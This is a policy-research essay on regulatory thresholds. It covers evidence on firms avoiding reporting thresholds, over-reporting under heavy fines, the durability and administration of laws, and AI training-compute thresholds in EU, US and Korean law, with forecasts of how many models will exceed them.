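When a law requires reports only from firms above a threshold, firms that stay below it to avoid reporting also damage the information that officials use to judge the law. In 1986, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed some 2,000 people, Congress required American factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year. Suppose the threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds, and a plant uses 11,000 and releases 500. If the plant uses 9,900 pounds the next year and still releases 500, it no longer has to report, and the public register shows its releases falling from 500 pounds to zero.

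Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, measured this error in Massachusetts, where state law requires factories to report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's form also includes an optional question about why a factory stopped reporting a chemical. An earlier version of the study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next. Factories answered the question in about a third of these cases, and two-thirds of the answers were that the factory still used the chemical but had dropped below the threshold.

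When a factory gave no answer, Bennear predicted its reason from its industry, its releases, the year and how close it had been to the threshold. Nobody knows what the missing factories released, so she calculated the statewide trend under several assumptions.

| Assumption about factories that dropped below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 | Share of the reported fall that is artificial |
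|---|---|---|
| They released nothing, as the register implies | 54% | None |
| Their releases fell at the average rate of factories still reporting | 36% | About a third |
| Their releases stayed at the last reported level | 31% | About two-fifths |

The well-known finding that up to 40 per cent of the decline may be artificial is therefore a worst case. Counting only the factories that gave this reason lowers the maximum to about 15 per cent. Releases fell in every version, so the register correctly showed that pollution had decreased, but using it to calculate the benefit per dollar spent could have given a badly wrong answer.

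Comparisons between factories were less reliable. Bennear divided the factories into four groups by their releases and found that adding the missing releases could move up to 45 per cent of them to another group. Two-thirds of the factories in the cleanest group might not belong there, compared with a quarter of those in the dirtiest. On the strictest count, those shares fall to a third and 7 per cent. A regulator could therefore use the register fairly well to find the worst polluters, but if it rewarded the factories that looked cleanest, it would often reward some that looked clean only because they had stopped reporting.

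The error also grew over time. Only about 2 to 4 per cent of releases dropped out of the register in any one year, but they stayed out while the reported total shrank. By 1999 the worst-case estimate of total releases was 57 per cent higher than the reported figure. The error can arise without cheating. Some factories may have cut their use of a chemical for good reasons, and their missing releases distort the trend just as much.

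A register of AI incidents that covers only developers above a threshold could go wrong in the same way. If a developer falls below the threshold, its incidents are no longer counted and the industry appears safer. One inexpensive remedy would be to ask a question like Massachusetts's optional one but require an answer. A law could also require a company that drops out to file a short report for two or three more years, so that analysts can tell whether incidents have fallen or are just no longer reported.

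### Penalties that produce too many reports

Lawmakers who worry about missing reports tend to raise the penalty for not reporting, which can backfire. Under anti-money-laundering law, banks must report suspicious payments to the authorities, and they face fines if they fail to report one that turns out to be laundering. Takáts (2011) argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that excessive fines make banks report payments they hardly suspect, so that "more reports can mean less information".

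To illustrate the mechanism, suppose that filing a report costs a bank $100 and that the authorities eventually discover all laundering. The bank handles 100 payments each with a 50 per cent chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5 per cent chance, and 20,000 with a 0.5 per cent chance. It reports a payment whenever the chance of laundering multiplied by the fine for not reporting it is more than $100. The authorities have enough staff to investigate 100 reports and cannot tell from the reports which payments are the most suspicious.

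| Fine for each missed case | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases found by investigating 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| $100,000 | 21,100 | 200 | 1 |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports four times as many genuine cases as under the lowest, but the authorities find almost none of them. The bank knows which payments looked worst, but the authorities can no longer tell from its reports. In the extreme case, the bank reports every payment, which gives the authorities no more information than if it had reported none.

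Making each report more expensive for the bank would help in the example. If a report cost $1,000 to prepare and the fine were $10,000, the bank would again report only the 100 most suspicious payments. Having the bank grade its suspicions, with reasons an official can check, would also help, because investigators could start with the strongest cases. A larger staff would help too, but under the highest fine the authorities would need to investigate over 5,000 reports to find 50 cases.

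Takáts found the available evidence on reporting consistent with the model, and dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) call excessive reporting a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address. Evidence from Italy is more favourable to strict oversight. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after an inspection with banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

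The two findings are compatible. Takáts's argument concerns fines for missed cases, which a bank can guard against by reporting everything. An inspector, however, can examine how a bank decides what to report, and a bank that reports everything has little evidence of such decisions. For AI incident reports, this favours a moderate fine for concealing a serious event, along with occasional inspections of how the company sorts its incidents. A very large fine combined with a vague definition of "incident" would encourage companies to report every odd output. A fee for each report might work for banks but would be unwise for AI developers, who already have reasons to keep quiet about their failures.

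### Applying the results to a handful of AI developers

Researchers cannot run a bunching study on frontier AI developers. Siedlarek and Wang had to leave out the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were anywhere near it, and an AI threshold might have about as many models nearby. If six models were each equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would be below the threshold 11 per cent of the time by chance alone. Researchers can also compare bank sizes with a pattern that is fairly stable from year to year, but AI models change too quickly to provide one.

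With so few companies, though, officials can investigate each case, which they cannot do for thousands of French employers with 49 workers. They can ask six AI companies how large a training run they first planned and why they reduced it. The law would have to give officials access to planning documents and to a record of computing use that the company does not control.

The reasoning about incentives applies to AI better than the numbers do. An AI company just above a threshold probably loses little by training a slightly smaller model, just as a bank loses little by being slightly smaller, so even a light duty may cause some avoidance. This need not worry regulators much, because the uncertainty about where to set the threshold is far larger than the gap such avoidance creates. A model 5 or 10 per cent below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about as dangerous as one just above it. Avoidance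 matters more if a company can get well below the threshold without giving up capability, by changing either its methods or which compute it counts.

Bank regulators have prevented some kinds of evasion through their choice of what to measure. The $10 billion threshold applies to a holding company's total assets, so a bank cannot avoid it by splitting into smaller subsidiaries. Regulators also used waiting periods so that a temporary change in size would not decide a bank's status. The stress tests began only after four consecutive quarters above $10 billion, and a bank lost its simpler lending evaluation only after ending two years in a row above $250 million. An AI law could likewise combine the computation of affiliated companies, but it should not copy the waiting periods in full, since a developer could train and release several models in two years. It would be safer to apply the duties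 as soon as a company crosses the threshold and keep them in force for a year or two after it drops back below.

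## Studies of how long laws last and how politics affects their administration

Congress kept the $10 billion threshold in force for years, so economists could study how banks avoided it. An AI law might not last that long. Congress can repeal it, rewrite it or stop funding it, and a new president can put someone who dislikes it in charge of the agency that administers it. Political scientists have measured how often this happens to other American laws and programmes.

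### Which laws Congress amends and which it repeals

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, followed significant acts of Congress to learn why some kept their original terms while Congress soon strengthened or weakened others. Congress was more likely to amend laws enacted under divided government (when the president's party does not control both chambers) or when the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. In either situation, a law needs votes from people who want different things, and some of them may reopen the bargain later. A unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from change.

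Research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead seems to contradict this. As the political scientist Eric Patashnik described it in an interview for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, they found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only the majority party supported than one that half of each party supported, whatever the total number of votes.

Both findings can be right, because legislators who helped write a compromise may want to adjust it but keep it, while those who had no part in a law may campaign on repealing it. An AI bill passed with votes from both parties will therefore probably be amended more often but face a lower risk of repeal. That is a good trade for a law that will need updating anyway, unless the amendments remove the main duties it imposes.

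Laws are difficult to repeal. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber of five types of bill introduced over 60 years. Sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win over doubtful members, but sponsors of a repeal can offer them only a return to the earlier policy. Repeals mostly succeed when the majority party has few internal divisions and has just regained power after a long time in the minority. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress uses repeals to fix defective laws.

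Federal programmes are most at risk in their first ten years. Patashnik cites a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who estimated that a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing substantially or ending in each of those years. At 4.5 per cent a year, about 37 per cent of programmes would have changed substantially or ended after a decade. The chance of termination alone was about 1 per cent a year.

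Congress can also disable part of a law without repealing the whole. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law of 2010, but they cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero. Congress also removed a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs, two of the parts economists had thought most important for limiting spending. The Act still counts as having survived, and an AI law could similarly survive with its reporting form but without the power to block a release.

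A law can weaken before Congress changes it. People who expect Congress to revise or rescind a law have less reason to invest in complying, according to the description of a later research project by Maltzman and Shipan on Grantome, a database of research grants.

### Narrow wins and losses at the ballot box

It is hard to tell whether passing a law makes a lasting difference, because a law that survives for decades may be one that people wanted all along. To get around this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49.5 per cent, and something as trivial as the weather may decide which passes. Across hundreds of such votes, later differences between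 the measures that passed and those that failed should therefore come from passage itself. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*.

Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force by more than 40 percentage points, and the effect was still that large 20, 40 and 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. So about half of the policies that passed and were still in force would probably have become law even if they had lost the vote. Most of the failed policies that eventually became law did so in the first few years or decades.

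Supporters of local land conservation measures also tried again after losing. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill and Lang (2023) found that municipalities where a measure narrowly failed later held, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than those where one narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more. A narrow defeat was therefore often permanent, even where supporters could easily ask the voters again.

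Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Interest in an issue is unusually high when it reaches the ballot and usually falls afterwards, so neither side has much reason to reopen it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters came to like a policy after it passed, or that policies created their own support. Policies were less persistent if they had attracted more news coverage before the election cycle or directly affected more people. The expected size of their effects made no clear difference.

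The pattern was weaker for policies that legislators can adjust by degrees. When a tax or an act of Congress narrowly failed, a milder version often passed later, so the first vote mattered less. A compute threshold is as easy to adjust as a tax rate, and AI attracts far more attention than most state referendums, so a compute threshold will probably be less durable than the average policy in this sample.

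### Fading attention or new interests

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) gives a different explanation of why laws last. He examined sweeping federal reforms, including airline deregulation, emissions trading and changes to taxes and farm subsidies. In his account, the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and gave other people a stake in the new one. For example, a power company that has bought tradable pollution permits loses money if the government abolishes the market for them. Political scientists call such effects of a policy on later politics *policy feedback*.

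Feedback can also turn people against a law. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, call the power of reforms to change politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". In his 2023 book on backlash, *Countermobilization*, Patashnik argues that organised resistance requires a motive, the means to sustain it and opportunities to act. Using New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019, he found that backlash had become more frequent since the 1970s, which he attributes partly to growing polarisation. In a review of the book, SoRelle (2025) objects that his definition of backlash is broad enough to include ordinary lobbying by groups that stand to lose money.

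Frontier AI laws meet all three conditions, although SoRelle might call the resulting resistance ordinary lobbying. The costs fall on a few rich companies, which can fight in Congress, state legislatures, agencies and courts, while the benefits are spread across the public. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik says that scattered benefits combined with large short-term losses for particular groups are a warning sign that a policy will not last.

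The two accounts disagree about whether a law needs defenders. Freitas-Groff holds that a law can survive because its opponents lose interest, while Patashnik holds that opponents may keep fighting for years, so a law needs people who will lose something if it goes. Most of the narrowly defeated policies were still not in force a century later, which favours Freitas-Groff's view because a policy that never took effect can't have created supporters. But the arrangements that those policies would have replaced may have had defenders.

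A better test would look at what happens when attention returns, such as after an accident or scandal decades later. If laws last only because people forget them, renewed attention should endanger all of them about equally. If Patashnik is right, laws that led firms to make costly investments should survive more often. A researcher could classify the policies in the referendum sample by whether they led to such investments. Freitas-Groff compared policies by topic and found similar persistence, which counts somewhat against Patashnik, but topic is only a rough guide to who gains from a law.

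Until someone runs that test, drafters of AI laws should probably plan on Patashnik's account, because those laws resemble the prominent federal reforms he studied more than an average state referendum. The three policy types would create different defenders. Licensing delays new competitors, so companies that already hold a licence have a reason to defend the system, but they may also try to capture the licensor. Published reports could become useful to insurers, journalists and investors. Nobody gains from a compute threshold itself, so its defenders would have to be people who benefit from the duty attached to it, such as auditors whose income depends on compulsory audits.

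### Officials whose party is out of power

In the United States, most of the officials who carry out a law keep their jobs when a new president takes office. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. The mix of parties among political appointees changed sharply with each new president, but the mix among career civil servants hardly changed. So at any time, many civil servants were working for a president from the other party.

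To find out whether this affected their work, Spenkuch and colleagues studied procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, because cost overruns and delays are measurable. Using data on more than 15,000 officers and 1.08 million contracts, they compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. A permanent difference in skill between Democratic and Republican officers therefore can't explain the result.

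When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns rose by about 1 per cent of the contract's initial value. The average overrun was 18.6 per cent, so overruns grew by about 6 per cent. Almost all of the effect came from contracts worth at least $25,000, where overruns rose by 1.8 percentage points. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late. Officers didn't receive harder work when the other party was in power. In surveys, federal employees reported putting in more effort and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House, so Spenkuch and colleagues think the likely cause is lower morale.

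The effect is small enough to suggest that an AI office staffed by career officials would keep working reasonably well under an unsympathetic president who left it alone. The effect could still be larger there than in procurement, because officials who read AI safety reports may disagree with the president about whether the law should exist, while Republicans and Democrats can easily agree that the government should not overpay for a roof. Judging a safety report is also more like managing a complex contract, where the effect was larger, than making a small purchase.

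### Programmes run by political appointees

Presidents have more influence over who runs an agency. During George W. Bush's presidency, the White House budget office graded federal programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) used the grades of 614 programmes to compare those run by political appointees with those run by career officials.

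| Bureau chief | Average grade | Average time in post | Had worked in the bureau before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career official | 69.6 | 38 months | 71% |
| Appointee confirmed by the Senate | 63.5 | 20 months | 25% |
| Other senior appointee | 58.7 | 17 months | 37% |

After Lewis controlled for programme type, budget and political origins, programmes run by appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower, about the distance between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Longer service and earlier experience in the bureau were associated with higher grades. Appointees had more experience managing private organisations, but it made no measurable difference.

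The grades are an imperfect measure, since the president's own staff oversaw them and programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower. Lewis argues that any favouritism would have helped the president's appointees, so the true gap may be wider. But when he replaced the scores with the budget office's five overall ratings, from ineffective to effective, the gap was no longer statistically clear in the full analysis. Appointees may also have run programmes that were harder in ways his controls missed.

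Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the work to 1,016 programmes and found that those run by managers from the president's campaign or party received the lowest grades. They could identify only 16 such managers, who ran 84 programmes, so a few bad appointments could account for much of the result.

Among the political factors Lewis studied, job security had the largest effect. Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, although only 7 per cent of the observations involved such chiefs. This gives some support for putting an AI licensor under a fixed-term head with experience in the field. But a fixed term only helps if the president respects it, and Christopher Hanson's dismissal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that presidents don't always do so.

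### Automated compliance under a new government

An efficient agency can also serve a government with different aims. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models a government that uses AI to help make administrative decisions. To make those decisions defensible, the government has to set fixed criteria, keep records and clearly separate actions that pass review from those that officials must examine further. A later government inherits this system and, if it wants to use an agency against its opponents, can revise each decision until the system passes it. In an ordinary agency, it would need to persuade many officials, some of whom might refuse or tell a journalist.

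In Peterson's model, clear criteria and good records at first make abuse easier to detect. Once they have deterred open violations, making the system more standardised and auditable can increase the danger, because insiders can learn exactly what will pass. A temporary push to automate can have lasting effects if later governments find the new procedures hard to undo. The argument is theoretical, with no data on how often this happens, and it assumes officials have enough access to try many versions.

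If an AI office screened licence applications automatically, a hostile government could help a favoured company adjust its application until it passed, and the record would look regular. Limiting repeat attempts and letting an outside body inspect every attempt, including failed ones, would make this harder. Disagreement between civil servants and presidents slightly raises the cost of government contracts, but it may be worth keeping here because officials who dislike an instruction are more likely to question it.

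### Laws passed in a crisis and laws that expire

Many people expect the first strict AI law to follow an accident, but there is little evidence on how long laws passed in response to crises last. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers major repeals from 1877 to 2012, found that Congress often repeals laws made for a war soon after the war ends. Other crisis laws have lasted for decades, including the drug amendments that followed thalidomide and the pollution register that followed Bhopal. Wartime rules look unnecessary once the war is over, but these laws still had a use because people went on taking medicines and living near chemical plants. An AI law passed after an accident is more likely to last if it covers a continuing activity, such as training large models, than if it covers only the kind of system that failed.

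A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a stated date unless the legislature renews it, so inaction ends the law instead of preserving it. Suppose a divided legislature has a 20 per cent chance of passing any given AI bill, whether it strengthens or weakens the law. A permanent law then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attempt to repeal it, while an expiring law has only a 20 per cent chance of renewal.

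Patashnik would set early expiry dates only for programmes, such as dental care for pensioners, whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal. He would make programmes with scattered or weak beneficiaries as permanent as possible, or at least try to get them through the first decade. AI safety laws belong in the second group, but their numerical thresholds go out of date quickly. A drafter could therefore make the duty permanent and let only the threshold expire. The law would also need to state what replaces an expired threshold. If the replacement is lower, companies will have a reason to help the legislature agree on a new threshold.

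### Duties that start when something happens

A legislature can make a duty begin when a stated event occurs instead of on a fixed date. For example, licensing might start once a test shows that any model can seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The closest statistical evidence concerns economic growth. In *More Laws, More Growth?*, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2022) analysed the texts of American state laws from 1965 to 2012 and found that additional legislation increased growth, and that the effect came from contingent clauses, which apply only under stated conditions. This suggests that such clauses can be useful when legislators are uncertain, but growth is a very different aim from preventing a rare disaster.

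Waiting to impose a duty can be better than starting now if the legislature will soon learn more about the risk. Suppose a licensing duty imposes a burden of 10 units whenever it starts, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A dangerous model will cause 40 units of harm without the duty and none with it. Starting now has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 40 − 10, or 2 units. If the legislature waits a year, it will learn whether the model is dangerous, but a dangerous model will already have done a quarter of its harm. The legislature will then impose the duty only if the model is dangerous, for an expected benefit of 0.3 × (30 − 10), or 6 units. Waiting is better in this example because it usually avoids a needless duty.

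That assumes the legislature will act once it knows the test result. If the bill has only a one-in-five chance of passing next year, the benefit of waiting falls to 1.2 units, and starting now is better. A law that passes today but takes effect when the test result arrives needs no second vote, so it keeps most of the 6 units as long as someone runs the test and reports the result honestly. But if three-quarters of the harm comes in the first year, waiting has no benefit even if the law takes effect as planned, because a duty that starts after that year would cost as much as the harm it prevented.

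An event that triggers licensing has to come before most of the harm. A test result may come early enough, but a major accident may not. Somebody also has to detect the event, so companies should have to report from the start, even if licensing waits. Postponing the reports would save companies some work but deprive the government of the information it needs to tell whether the event has happened.

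Delay also has political disadvantages. The Affordable Care Act imposed some visible costs early, while several of its main benefits began three or four years later, and Patashnik thinks this weakened its early support. Until an AI duty takes effect, auditors earn no income from it and companies have no past compliance spending to protect. Opponents can also postpone it again, as happened with parts of the EU's AI Act. Meanwhile, the agency needs trained staff ready to begin, and a future budget committee may see them as idle.

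### Laws that outlast their definitions

These studies measure how many years a policy lasts, and most of them record only whether it is still on the books or whether Congress has changed it. But an AI law's wording can stop fitting the technology long before anyone repeals the law, as happened with the supercomputer export controls. Suppose an AI law has a 95 per cent chance each year of staying unchanged, and its definition of a frontier model has a 60 per cent chance each year of still fitting the dangerous models. After five years, the law has a 77 per cent chance of being unchanged, but its definition has an 8 per cent chance of still fitting. A durability study would therefore count most of the laws that had become useless as successes.

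Some laws in the existing samples became obsolete, but slowly. When Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, passing a referendum had an even larger lasting effect, because states often remove obsolete policies. None of these studies covers a field in which a law could become obsolete before the next election. They also cannot show whether a legislature would notice in time, since correcting a state tax or farm subsidy late usually wastes money rather than causing deaths.

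Maltzman and Shipan treat an amended law as less durable whether Congress strengthened or weakened it. This makes sense for studying how long a political bargain lasts, but AI changes so quickly that an AI law left unamended for ten years would almost certainly have failed. To judge AI laws, researchers would need to record how each amendment changed the set of models covered and how long the law had been out of date before the amendment passed.

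## Measurements and forecasts of training-compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are a good case for studying how legal definitions age, because researchers can count the models above a threshold each year and estimate how much computation a given capability needs. Governments differ in the thresholds they set, how they change them, and which operations they count.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

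The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities.

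Because the threshold only creates a presumption, the Commission can designate a model below it, and a developer can contest the classification of a model above it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, notes that notice may be due before training ends. The developer can then argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but must prove it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

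A developer therefore gains nothing by dragging out a challenge, and the duties stay in force even if an overloaded office never replies. This is a sensible default for a law that may have too few staff to enforce it, and unlike a licensing requirement, it doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model in the meantime.

The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary, through a *delegated act*, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities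 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Having an easy way to update the threshold did not settle whether or when officials would use it.

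### The 10^26 figure in American and Korean law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. In January 2025, his administration used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that restricted models above that threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order and announced in May that it would rescind the export rule.

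The threshold survived in California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a California department must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold to a government decree, which also sets it at 10^26 FLOP for safety duties.

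A Korean or European government that wants to weaken the law can raise the threshold without passing a statute. In California, changing the threshold requires a legislative vote, which makes it harder to weaken the law but also harder to correct an outdated number.

### What developers have to count

Developers normally calculate their own training compute. Training a typical language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A company knows the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can predict whether a run will cross a threshold.

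Deciding which computation to count is harder. A non-binding recital of the AI Act includes *pre-training* (the main training run), the generation of artificial data, and *fine-tuning* (further training that adapts a model). SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and other material changes. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that research linking computation to performance is about pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, and that companies fine-tune the same model so often that recounting would be impractical. Their second reason is weaker now that developers use much more computation for reinforcement learning after pre-training.

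Whether a law counts fine-tuning compute can decide whether it covers a model. The highest fine-tuning compute that Heim and Koessler found for a language model was about 14 per cent of its pre-training compute. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and 14 per cent more in fine-tuning reaches about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. California's law covers this model only because its 10^26 threshold counts both stages.

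Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute, so the rule exempts almost every company that modifies a model. This spares thousands of small firms, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more compute. A modification far below the threshold could therefore make a large difference to what a model can do.

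The guidelines are stricter about smaller copies. A developer can *distil* a large model by training a small one to imitate it, or *quantise* it by storing its parameters less precisely. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the compute of the original model counts when officials decide whether such a copy is general-purpose AI. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that keeping a model inside the company doesn't necessarily exempt it either.

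The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Developers can also arrange their work so that less of it counts towards a threshold, so officials need some power to examine models nominally below it.

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Compute appealed to regulators partly because it depends on physical equipment. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that AI chips are detectable, that governments can deny people access to them, and that a few companies control their production. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, which it can't do with test results or the number of users.

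In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against fixed compute thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She argued that nobody knows how closely risk follows compute and that the relationship keeps changing. She also argued that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that a count of training operations leaves out what people do with a model after training.

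Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds, which in their view is only to select models for testing. If a threshold selects a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and can then be released from further duties.

That reply works for harmless models above the threshold but not for dangerous ones below it, because nobody tests a model that the filter has let through. The dispute is therefore about how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, and evidence since 2024 has increasingly supported Hooker. *Beyond Training* suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability which would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Such a model would be well below both the European and the American thresholds.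 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU might still cover such models if their developer distilled them from larger ones and the Commission counts the larger models' compute at the 10^25 threshold too.

A training-compute threshold is least reliable for harms that require only a few successful uses. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for long reasoning every time a model is used. This cost makes it expensive to defraud millions of people with a small model that reasons at length, but it hardly affects someone who needs one good answer to a dangerous question.

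Hooker was right about how unstable the link between training compute and risk would be. But that does not give regulators another measure they can apply before training begins, so Heim and Koessler's argument for keeping compute as one filter among several still holds.

### Forecasts for the end of 2028

A first filter also has to leave a manageable number of models to examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models would exceed various thresholds. They used an Epoch AI database of notable models, meaning those that are widely used or cited, expensive, historically important or better than their predecessors. They based their estimates on 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because its records were probably incomplete.

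The forecast starts with a projection of the world's total AI compute. One source suggested that this total would grow 3.4-fold a year, while the historical trend in training compute was 6.3-fold a year. The forecast gives the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. It then assumes that developers will use 40 per cent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

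Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9 per cent to models between ten and a hundred times smaller. They assumed that similar proportions would continue and that the largest model would use between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. They drew models at random until they had used up the compute in each size class, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

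| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above a fixed threshold also grows each year. At 10^25 FLOP, the median forecasts imply 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 for the end of 2026 would reduce the median count from 77 to 24, but the count would reach 81 two years later, so a tenfold increase offsets about two years of growth.

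Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from how much companies would invest in the largest training run. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030 it forecast 235, with 61 in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Both forecasts used the same database, so their agreement for 2027 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

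These counts differ from the number of models that a law covers. Some Chinese models are never available in Europe, and a few models above the threshold may be too specialised to count as general-purpose AI. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On the other hand, the database misses some models, and a regulator might count modified versions separately.

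Even a rough count of models helps in planning an agency. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. With that staff, the median forecast implies about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028. Reading safety reports, checking tests and investigating incidents for even two frontier models keeps an official busy, although not every old model has to be re-examined each year.

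### Checking the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their 90 per cent ranges contained every observed count. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, which seems too strong because they had fitted the model to data from the same years, and some ranges were so wide that missing would have been difficult. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the observed count was 54.

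Later counts are a fairer test of the forecasts. Kumar and Manning forecast 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI found 24, although the forecast used the known size of that year's largest model. Epoch AI's later list, whose newest models date from about mid-2025, contains 33, close to the midpoint of 34 between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out, so the true number by then could have been as high as 55.

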